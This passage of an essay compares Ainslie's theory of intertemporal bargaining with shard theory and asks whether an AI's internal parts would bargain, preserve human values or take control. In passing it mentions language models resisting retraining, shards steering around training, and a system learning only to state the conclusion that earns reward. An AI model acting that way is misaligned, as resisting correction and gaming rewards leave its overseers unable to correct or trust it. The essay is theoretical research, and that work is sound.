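Ainslie thinks this explains why a single drink can end months of sobriety. He cites an experiment in which alcoholic volunteers drank either an alcoholic punch or a placebo that tasted the same. Believing they had drunk alcohol made them crave more, but the alcohol itself did not. This fits the idea that a lapse does harm through what the drinker infers from it about herself, although the belief might also trigger craving because she associates drinking with more drinking.

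Some people have broken so many resolutions that they can't think of a new one they would believe. Ainslie compares this to bankruptcy. In his view, the advice of groups such as Alcoholics Anonymous to resolve to stay sober one day at a time lets people start bargaining again when there is little trust.

### Experiments on bundled choices

Kirby and Guastello tested the idea in 2001 with students who faced a series of choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. They divided the students into three groups. One group expected to choose again on each later date. The second group expected the same, but was also told that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. In the third group, the first choice determined all the later ones.

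Suggesting to students that their choices were linked made them more willing to wait, and actually linking the choices had a larger effect. *Choice bundling, unpacked* (Stein and Madden, 2021) reports that the effect of the suggestion was significant for food but fell just short of significance for money. Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues (2011) used the same three conditions with smokers and non-smokers, and found that the suggestion made smokers significantly more willing to wait for money. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a 2019 systematic review, found four experiments on bundled choices, three of which showed that bundling made people more patient.

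Settling the whole series at once had the larger effect, but this is no evidence of bargaining, because it leaves no later choice to make. The person only has to add up the discounted rewards and compare 67.4 with 65.5. Rats also become more patient when one choice produces a series of rewards. The suggestion is the better test of bargaining because it leaves people free to choose differently next time.

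Stein and Madden's own experiment is also about addition. They asked 252 adults online to choose between hypothetical sums of $500 and $1,000, paid in one, three or nine instalments. The totals stayed fixed so that people could not be more patient just because a bundle was worth more. On average, participants would wait about 266 days for the larger sum as a single payment, 443 days per instalment for three instalments and 715 days per instalment for nine. These results were close to what adding up hyperbolically discounted rewards predicts, but people varied too much for Stein and Madden to establish a match. A later study of smokers, *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains in Cigarette Smokers*, found a larger effect when the choices involved losing money.

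Ainslie and colleagues criticize both earlier studies, including the one Ainslie co-wrote. Kirby and Guastello never contacted the students for the later choices, and by telling one group that present choices predict later ones, they may have hinted at the behaviour they hoped to see. Hofmeyr and colleagues based each offer on the participant's previous answers, which can give people a reason to misstate their preferences.

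In their own experiment, Ainslie and colleagues had 230 students each make 70 decisions about real money. Each decision was between a smaller payment, from $10 to $300, and a larger one 28 days later. Some students made single choices, while others made two or three at a time, with payment dates 35 days apart. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate what share of the decisions fitted exponential discounting. That share should be higher when people bundle their choices, and it was 73.7% for grouped choices, compared with 29.5% for single ones.

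This suggests that seeing a series makes people choose more consistently. However, the estimated discount rates did not fall, so there is no evidence here that they became more patient. The students also made every choice in one sitting, so none of them had to keep an earlier resolution when tempted later. In his 2013 paper, Ainslie describes the earlier experiments on people as no more than suggestive.

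Some psychologists propose that people exercise less self-control when they see a choice as one of many. Someone who expects to eat a healthy breakfast tomorrow may feel free to have a less healthy one today. This corresponds to the pattern worth 72.4 in the table. Thinking about later choices should therefore help self-control only if the person believes that today's choice affects those later ones.

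### Two players in place of two selves

Cooperation between one person's successive selves is difficult to study experimentally, so Monterosso, Ainslie and colleagues used pairs of people as an analogy in *The fragility of cooperation* (2002). Forty-five pairs played a median of 1,807 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money. Once a pair was steadily cooperating or steadily defecting, the researchers falsely told each player that the other had switched, and then that the other had switched back.

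Pairs settled into cooperation more often than defection, but false reports disrupted cooperation more than they disrupted defection. One false report of a defection still affected play after seven reports of renewed cooperation. In pairs that had been defecting, a single report of defection undid the effect of four false reports of cooperation.

If successive selves behave like these players, one lapse will do more damage than several good days can repair. But a person can't punish her past self for a lapse, as each player could punish a partner who cheated. What she does next week can influence her today only if she foresees it and cares about it.

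### Bratman's objection

The philosopher Michael Bratman questioned the mechanism in *Planning and Temptation*, an essay from the mid-1990s. He imagines a pianist who plays at a club every night and has dinner beforehand with a friend, who offers him good wine that makes him play worse. Each morning he prefers to turn it down that evening, but at dinner he wants to drink it.

On Ainslie's account, the pianist should treat tonight's choice as a test case for later nights. Bratman asks why that gives him a reason to refuse the wine. If refusing tonight is only evidence that he will refuse in future, then refusing in order to get that evidence is like pushing up the needle of a barometer to improve the weather. At dinner he can decide only about tonight's glass.

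Bratman prefers to explain self-control through planning. The pianist has a policy of not drinking before he plays, and a sensible planner doesn't reconsider a policy every time his preferences shift. In later work, Bratman added that it matters whether the person would regret having abandoned the plan. This explanation involves only one agent, so there is no second party to bargain with.

Ainslie replies that tonight's choice affects later ones because the pianist will look back on it. Tomorrow he will be more willing to refuse the wine if he expects to keep refusing it, and that expectation will depend partly on what he did tonight. So tonight's choice is both evidence of how he will act later and one of the causes.

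The reply seems right but limited, because it makes the pianist's reason to refuse depend on how much he would learn from a lapse. If he has refused a thousand times, he may learn little from drinking one glass. If he were certain to forget drinking it, he would learn nothing, but his policy would still require him to refuse.

The two explanations also make different predictions when the disagreement outcome changes. Suppose the club will stop serving wine from tomorrow. The pianist will then stay sober on later nights whatever he does now, so the threat disappears and a bargainer should drink tonight. The values in the table are 72.4 for giving in and 67.4 for waiting. A planner's policy against drinking before a performance still applies tonight. None of the experiments on bundled choices included such a comparison.

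### Whole people and parts of people

In *"Eyes Open" Self Control* (2012), Ainslie writes that a person can make these contracts with her later selves without a separate faculty of will or brain centres with incompatible goals. Each party is the whole person, with her memory, her knowledge of the world and her ability to foresee what she will want next. If Turner's guess is right, shards have no world model of their own with which to make such a forecast.

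Intertemporal bargaining comes close to meeting the five conditions for a strict bargain. Today's self and next week's self have different stakes because each gives most weight to the reward closest to her. If they don't cooperate, each takes the 55. Each acts on a forecast, and the value of the series gives her a reason to keep to the arrangement. The channel is the weakest part, because a person can pass a resolution on to her later self by remembering it, but the later self can't send back a counter-offer. Today's self has to imagine what the later self would accept, which makes this tacit bargaining at best.

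Other theorists think the conflict is between parts of the brain that are active at the same time. *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems* discusses a model in which "limbic" regions discount the future steeply and "cognitive" regions discount it less. Each discounts exponentially, but their competition produces a discount curve that looks hyperbolic.

These parts could produce the same changes of mind without bargaining. Suppose a person can have 55 on one day or 100 the next, and she values each reward by averaging two parts' valuations. One part keeps 10% of a reward's value for each day of delay, and the other keeps 90%. On the day, the 100 is worth (10 + 90)/2, or 50, so she takes the 55. Five days earlier, she prefers the 100, by 26.6 to 16.2. If she instead makes one decision on the day for that choice and the same choice in each of the next two weeks,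 she waits, because the 100s are worth 81.8 in total and the 55s 74.4. A fixed average therefore reproduces both the reversal and the effect of bundling.

In *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining*, a chapter of *Breakdown of Will*, Ainslie acknowledges that his theory conflicts with people's usual experience of themselves as basically unitary. He also finds it surprising that bundling has received so little recognition if it is central to forming intentions.

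### Udell's law student and the refusal of heroin

Udell's two examples in *Shard Theory* also involve people who act now because of what they would otherwise become. In the first, a person has an offer from a top law school. The salary would help with many of her goals, but she dislikes her own egotism and expects the school to make it worse. Udell argues that law school would repeatedly reinforce an egotistical shard, so her other shards use their combined influence to refuse the offer while they still have a veto. In the second, people avoid heroin because they foresee that it would create a powerful shard and leave their other values unserved.

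A single agent with a fixed utility function could make the law student's choice, though Udell thinks this would be mysterious because a career should be only a means to such an agent's ends. If she cares about her friends now and expects to neglect them once she becomes more egotistical, she has a reason, by her present standards, not to go to law school. She can weigh that reason against the salary without any negotiation between her parts.

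Even if she does consist of shards, Udell describes something more like a vote than a bargain. The other shards outweigh the egotistical one and offer it nothing. In a bargain, they might agree to law school on condition that she spends every summer doing unpaid legal work. The egotistical shard would get its prestige, and the others would get some protection against it. The shards would have trouble committing to this deal, because three years of reinforcement could make the egotistical shard strong enough to abandon the summer work. She might therefore refuse the place because her shards can't make a deal. A planner who didn't trust herself to keep the condition would also refuse, so we can't tell from the refusal alone which explanation is correct.

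Heroin is harder to explain as bargaining. Someone who has never taken the drug has no computations that heroin has reinforced, so she has no heroin shard to negotiate with or outvote. By avoiding the drug, she prevents one from forming. Her existing shards might still have to agree among themselves to avoid heroin, but Udell writes that people "reason now" about what would follow, which sounds like ordinary planning.

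Neither example is a clear case of Ainslie's bargaining. Accepting a place at law school is usually a single decision, so there is no series of similar choices to protect. Refusing the place is closer to destroying a packet of cigarettes, because it keeps the later self away from the temptation altogether. Deciding once never to try heroin does the same.

A former user who refuses heroin every day, by contrast, faces the same choice repeatedly, and one dose could destroy her confidence that she will refuse tomorrow. She may have a heroin shard, in Udell's sense, that becomes active when she sees a needle. But in Ainslie's account she bargains with the person she will be tomorrow, not the shard, which could influence her today simply by adding to the temptation.

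## Predictions that depend on whether the parts bargain

Writers on shard theory have used the idea of internal bargaining to forecast what more capable agents will do. One forecast is that human values will keep a share of the future even if they are a small part of what an AI system values. Another is that the most strategic shards will take control of the agent by cutting the others off from reinforcement. A third is that an agent's parts will keep trading until the whole agent acts on one utility function. If the parts only add up their influences, each forecast is either wrong or comes true for a different reason.

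### A small share of the future

In *Shard Theory*, Udell considers agents that developers have only partly succeeded in aligning. Training leaves such an agent with some shards for things people value and many others that nobody intended. He predicts that once all the shards become smarter, the human-value shards will "intelligently bargain for what we care about". They might get only a small fraction of the agent's blended utility function, but a small fraction of our lightcone, the part of the universe that events on Earth could ever affect, is still quite a lot. Alignment would then be a matter of degree, and a training method that made the human-value shards slightly stronger would be worth having.

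The hidden premise is that a small influence on decisions turns into a small share of the results. Suppose an agent has one resource to divide between two parts with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and each part's utility equals its share. If the majority part gets x, the weighted sum is

0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x

The total is highest when x is 1, so the minority gets nothing. Each unit adds 0.9 to the total if it goes to the majority and 0.1 if it goes to the minority, however much either already has.

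A weighted Nash bargain raises each party's gain to the power of its weight before multiplying. If both parts get nothing without a deal, the agent maximises

x^0.9 × (1 − x)^0.1

which gives x = 0.9. The minority gets a tenth, as Udell's forecast requires.

A sum can give the same answer as bargaining. If each part's utility is the logarithm of its share, the agent maximises 0.9 log x + 0.1 log(1 − x). This is the logarithm of the Nash product, so it peaks at the same point and the minority again gets a tenth. With logarithmic utility, going from 1% to 2% of the resource is worth as much as going from 50% to 100%, so the last few per cent matter more to the minority than to the majority. Square-root utilities are an intermediate case, in which the sum gives the minority about 1.2%. The forecast therefore depends on the shape of the utilities as well as on whether the parts bargain.

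Bargaining also has a condition of its own. Go back to utilities that equal the shares, and let d be what the majority would get without a deal, while the minority would get nothing. The minority's share is then

0.1 × (1 − d)

If d is 0.8, the minority gets 2%. If the majority can take everything without a deal, the minority gets nothing. A sum of logarithms would give it 10% in both cases.

So a human-value shard needs some way to leave the rest of the agent worse off when they disagree. The best defence of Udell's forecast is that large projects offer many chances for obstruction. If a plan has 100 necessary steps and the minority part can make each one fail 1% of the time, the plan succeeds about 37% of the time. With d at 0.37, the minority's share rises to about 6%. But obstruction gives the part bargaining power only if it would stop once the rest of the agent gave way. A part that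 interferes either way is a fault that further training would probably remove. Udell himself expects agentic shards to "completely route around" smaller, non-agentic ones whose ends conflict with theirs.

A minority can also get something without any power to obstruct, if it wants different things from the majority. Turner suggested, for example, that one kind of comet might be better for making diamonds and another for making staples. Suppose the majority has a weight of 0.9 and the minority 0.1, and each values all the comets at 100 in total. The icy comets account for 5 of the majority's 100 and 60 of the minority's. Maximizing the weighted sum gives the icy comets to the minority, because 0.1 × 60 is 6 and 0.9 × 5 is only 4.5. How much of what people care about survives would then depend on how much it competes for resources with everything else the agent values.

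Random sampling could also preserve a share for the minority. If the agent divides the future into a thousand parcels, and the majority's logit is 2.2 higher for each one, sampling from the softmax would give the minority about a hundred of them. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring option would give it none. Developers usually choose between these settings when they run a system, so the minority's share would depend on a setting that they, or the agent itself, could change.

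### Starving a rival of reinforcement

The fifth of Chan's nine theses is that the relatively agentic shards will end up in control. Chan calls a shard agentic if it has a specific goal and pursues it strategically in every context. Other shards may be little more than reflexes. In one of Chan's examples, a person's shard for being healthy steers them away from a sweet shop, so their shard for sweets never becomes active and reward never strengthens it. In another, a shard for getting work done does the same to a shard for video games. Reward keeps strengthening the agentic shards, and the others gradually lose influence.

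This conflicts with Udell's forecast unless the human-value shards are among the agentic ones. A kindness shard that responds only to a person in distress could lose all its influence to a strategic rival that avoids such people. To prevent this, the kindness shard would need to become strategic before its rivals did, or at least before it had lost its influence to them.

Steering of this kind requires a good deal from one component:

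- It has to be active before its rival is, while the agent can still avoid whatever would activate the rival.
- It needs access to a forecast that the rival will become active and earn reward.
- Its own push has to change with that forecast, and because of what the forecast implies for its later influence.
- It has to outweigh everything else that affects the agent's choice of route.

The component doesn't need a private world model for this, because it could use a forecast that the whole network shares. The third requirement is the hardest to meet, because a network might well represent that the sweet shop is round the corner without any component having a preference about what training will do to it.

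Some of the same behaviour would occur if shards only added up their influences. Suppose a shard for work pulls a person towards the office, and the sweet shop is on another street, so she never passes it. Each day's reward adds 0.01 to the work shard's logit and nothing to the sweets shard's, and the two logits start equal. After 500 days, the work shard's logit is 5 higher, and softmax gives that shard control more than 99% of the time. It has taken over because of where the office is, through the competition for credit described earlier.

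Even a learner with no shards can get locked into one behavior. Chan gives the example of an algorithm that starts with low reward estimates for every route and always takes the one that has given the most reward so far. Once a route gives any reward, the algorithm keeps taking it and never learns how much the others would give. The policy then stops changing, even though it doesn't represent the possibility of change.

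Avoidance might not weaken the rival much either, because a computation that stays inactive may keep its weights. Chan suggests that regularisation, meaning training rules that keep a network simple, would gradually remove it. One common rule shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If it shrank them by 0.1%, an unused weight would fall to 37% of its original size after 1,000 steps and below 1% after 5,000. Without such a rule, the rival could lie dormant and return at full strength, as the alcohol shard does in Udell's account of binge drinking. An agent would keep all its dormant shards once its developers stopped training it.

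The case for the thesis is stronger if the foresight belongs to the whole agent. People plan their routes to avoid temptation, and some language models resist retraining. A capable agent that dislikes one of its own tendencies could deliberately plan around it. The tendency would then lose influence, roughly as the thesis predicts, although no component would have outmanoeuvred another. Chan was ambivalent about the mechanism and thought the parts might merge and reconcile instead of fighting for power.

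Researchers could separate these explanations by giving an agent two routes to the same reward. The shorter route would pass a cue that activates a rival goal and leads to extra training on that goal, while the slightly longer route would avoid the cue. An agent that follows its accumulated pushes should take the shorter route once the cue no longer affects its immediate reward. A strategic agent should take the longer route, but only while it expects the extra training. To attribute the strategy to one component, researchers would also need to change that component's forecast and no other, as in the earlier test for a strict bargain.

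### Trading until one utility function is left

Udell claims that shards that negotiated perfectly would act like a single utility maximiser. John Wentworth and David Lorell offer a mechanism for this in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They argue that subagents with different preferences have an incentive to sign contracts with one another, and that these contracts turn the group into one utility maximiser.

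Their example is two people who have to share a pizza. Both like sausage best and cheese least. In between, John prefers pepperoni, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David prefers anchovy, then pepperoni, then mushroom. When someone offers them a different pizza for the one they have, they trade only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Together, they have incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of pizzas they prefer neither and would not trade in either direction.

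Treating such pairs as ties doesn't work. Mushroom would tie with anchovy, and anchovy with pepperoni, so mushroom would have to tie with pepperoni. But both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

John and David miss out by using their vetoes. If John allowed the trade from mushroom to anchovy and David allowed the trade from anchovy to pepperoni, some of their mushroom pizzas would in effect become pepperoni. The contract has to balance these concessions, because David would lose out if he gave up anchovy more often than John accepted it. Wentworth and Lorell balance them with random numbers. For example, there might be a 30% chance that the pair hold mushroom and are offered anchovy, and a 60% chance that they hold anchovy and are offered pepperoni. John would promise always to allow the first trade, and David would promise to allow the second with a probability of one half.

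| Final pizza | Chance without the contract | Chance with the contract | Worth to John | Worth to David |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 30% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Anchovy | 60% | 60% | 0 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 0% | 30% | 2 | 1 |

The chance of anchovy stays the same, and all of mushroom's chance has moved to pepperoni. John's average rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and David's from 1.2 to 1.5.

Wentworth and Lorell show that a contract of this kind can help whenever a group prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option. If the group's preferences have no such gap, one utility function can describe its choices. So the group has a reason to keep contracting until no gaps remain. Wentworth and Lorell do not say which utility function it will reach. Even when the parties can sign any contract, they still face a bargaining problem, and bargaining can fail.

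The contract works only if it is binding, because John does better to veto the trade when the pair hold mushroom and are offered anchovy. If he breaks his promise every time and David keeps his, John's average rises to 0.9 and David's falls to 0.9, which is worse for David than having no contract. David should therefore refuse to sign unless something makes John keep his promise. Two people can enforce a contract in court, but two circuits in one network need some internal substitute, such as a memory of the contract that neither can override.

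Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a related oddity, which is that their subagents think about the future when they sign but ignore it when they trade. They suggest this makes sense if an outside process, such as a designer, evolution or gradient descent, sets the preferences in advance. The commitment problem then disappears, because a subagent can't break a rule that training has built into the weights. But the guarantee that everyone gains also disappears. Training on one reward removes John's veto if that earns more reward, and doesn't compensate him. The result might be a single utility function that gives him no weight.

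Adding up influences leads to a single utility function more directly. If every part assigns a number to each outcome and the weights are fixed, their weighted sum ranks all the outcomes, leaving no unranked pairs for a contract to settle. Inconsistency arises when the weights depend on the context. An agent might prefer juice to a toy in the kitchen and the toy to juice in the playroom, and pay a little to swap them each time it changes rooms. Parts that could bargain would agree on a rule for both rooms to avoid this waste, even without further training, whereas an agent whose parts only add up their influences would keep paying until training changed the weights.

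The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument. He had proposed using incomplete preferences to build an agent that doesn't resist being switched off, and Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion threatened that plan. In a comment on their essay, Thornley objected that they consider only one way to act on incomplete preferences, vetoing any trade that looks worse by one of the rankings. An agent could instead look ahead and avoid any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by every ranking and better by at least one. He calls this the Caprice Rule.

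Suppose an agent with both John's and David's rankings holds mushroom, and knows that it can swap the mushroom for anchovy and then the anchovy for pepperoni. It won't keep the mushroom, because both rankings place pepperoni above mushroom. It may stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, and it doesn't need a preference between them. It avoids the loss without any contract, and its preferences are still incomplete.

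Wentworth replied that agents rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley answered that knowing the probabilities is enough. With the values in the table, accepting anchovy with a 60% chance of a later swap for pepperoni is worth 1.2 by John's ranking and 1.4 by David's. Each value is higher than mushroom's by the same ranking, so the agent accepts. With a 40% chance, accepting is worth only 0.8 by John's ranking, and the agent may accept or refuse. Another commenter thought that such an agent would behave indistinguishably from one with complete preferences. If so, watching it trade would not show whether its parts had merged. Thornley also conceded that his own plan has a weakness, because an agent with gaps in its preferences may have no reason to keep those gaps.

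Real markets give a reason to doubt that the components would trade until they behaved like a single agent. Traders have courts, written contracts and a strong interest in getting richer, yet Wentworth and Lorell report that most economists deny that a typical market behaves like a single agent. They conclude that if the economists are right, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts. But those contracts may cost more than they are worth. Private information can also prevent trades. Under the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, a buyer and a seller who each keep their own valuation private cannot in general be sure of making every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Components that keep separate world models might have the same difficulty, though components that share their information would not.

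### Whether more capable parts would bargain

In *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* (2025), Richard Ngo argues for thinking of intelligent agents as coalitions of subagents that cooperate and compete, a proposal he calls coalitional agency. By "scale-free" he means that the same theory should apply to the parts of a mind, a person and a group of people. He thinks merging the subagents into one fixed utility function is too inflexible, and looks for decision procedures that give each subagent a reason to be honest about what it wants. His candidates include auctions, votes and prediction markets.

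This gives some support to the bargaining view of future systems. Several conditions for a bargain depend on capability. The maze network had no memory, and a circuit in a single forward pass has little ability to forecast. A system that works on one project for weeks, keeps notes and models its own behaviour could record a concession, predict how one of its tendencies will respond to a plan and notice when it has broken an earlier resolution. If it also has tendencies with different aims, a settlement between them would be useful because it would help the system avoid repeatedly undoing its own work.

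Greater capability doesn't give a network's parts separate stakes, though. One objection to scale-free theories is that parts cooperate on the scale at which selection acts on them. Ants in a colony survive or die out together, so they mostly cooperate. Ordinary training rewards a whole network for its output, which should make its components similar to ants in this respect. Ngo's later work with Lee and Kondor on pooling doesn't remove the objection, because the members of a pool can all gain without making a deal. The bargaining view looks more plausible for systems that developers assemble from separately rewarded parts, or whose training has left them with conflicting aims about what to do next.

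The outcome also depends on which procedure the parts use. In an auction with honest bids, a part that always bids slightly less than its rival gets nothing, as it does in the linear sum. A coalition that used such an auction could be stable and efficient and still leave out human values.

### What happens to the weights on reflection

All these calculations assume that a part's weight today carries over to when the agent settles its values. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects this assumption in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022).

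His target was Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), a story about how developers might train a system to make lots of diamonds. They give it increasingly hard tasks, such as walking to a diamond, winning chess games against itself and solving mazes, and put a diamond at the end of each one. Turner considers a system that cares only about diamonds extremely hard to build, and he doesn't aim for one. He expects a strong diamond shard along with others, and what he calls a "values handshake" between them once the system can reflect on itself.

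Soares expects tasks that demand real thinking to reinforce many aims that have nothing to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. He also expects the diamond-related aims to differ from the intended one, so that the system might value glitter, or being near diamonds, instead of there being more diamonds. When the system reflects, he thinks the result depends heavily on how it resolves conflicts among its aims. His example is a person who strongly enjoys mocking a rival group but also feels faintly uneasy about it. We can't tell from the strength of these feelings which one will survive reflection. If the enjoyment has a weight of 0.9 and the unease 0.1, a sum and a weighted Nash bargain both favour the enjoyment, but a person who thinks it over may decide to give up the mockery altogether.

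Turner mainly replied that an agent uses its present values to choose its future ones. If it mostly judges plans by how many diamonds they lead to, it will reject a plan to adopt values that would lead to fewer diamonds. He agreed that reflection seemed sensitive in some ways, and wanted to see a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions. He expects a diamond shard and a staple shard to trade, because they only compete for materials. A taste for mocking outsiders, however, opposes kindness directly, so it may disappear if kindness is active in more situations and has more influence on reflection.

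The first reply helps a shard that is already dominant. It does little for a human-value shard with a weight of 0.1, which can't vote down the majority's plan for new values and would need a veto or something to offer. The distinction between kinds of conflict is more useful for this weaker shard. If people mainly want somewhere to live and the rest of the agent wants raw materials from distant stars, trade or even a weighted sum could leave both well off. There may be no such arrangement if the agent has an aim that directly opposes human welfare.

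Another commenter on Soares's post doubted that every shard would get a term in the final utility function. On this view, the agent will mostly keep the values most closely connected to its planning and reflection, such as a drive to do science or gain power, and treat the rest as arbitrary urges to plan around. People who want ice cream whenever they see it don't usually conclude that eating it is morally valuable. A human-value shard might end up in the same position if reward had attached it to the agent from outside without making it part of how the agent thinks.

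One suggested remedy is to treat reflection like any other training context and reward the system when its reflection reaches the intended conclusion. That might attach the right shard to the process of reflection, but it might equally teach the system just to state the conclusion that earns the reward. Researchers would need to look inside the system to tell which had happened.

The commenters also argued about a natural case, human evolution, which favoured having children but gave people narrower drives, such as wanting sex and wanting their children to be safe. One commenter asked whether anyone expects people to stop having children as they grow smarter and more powerful. Another answered that people with more education and income already tend to have fewer, partly because contraception has separated sex from reproduction, and that birth rates below replacement eventually leave no descendants.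 The first replied that most people in rich countries still have children, which is far from the total loss that Soares's institute predicts for human values in AI. Both descriptions fit a sum in which one pull towards having children has dropped out and others remain. The desire for children has survived so far without needing to bargain, but no agreement protects it if technology removes another of those pulls.
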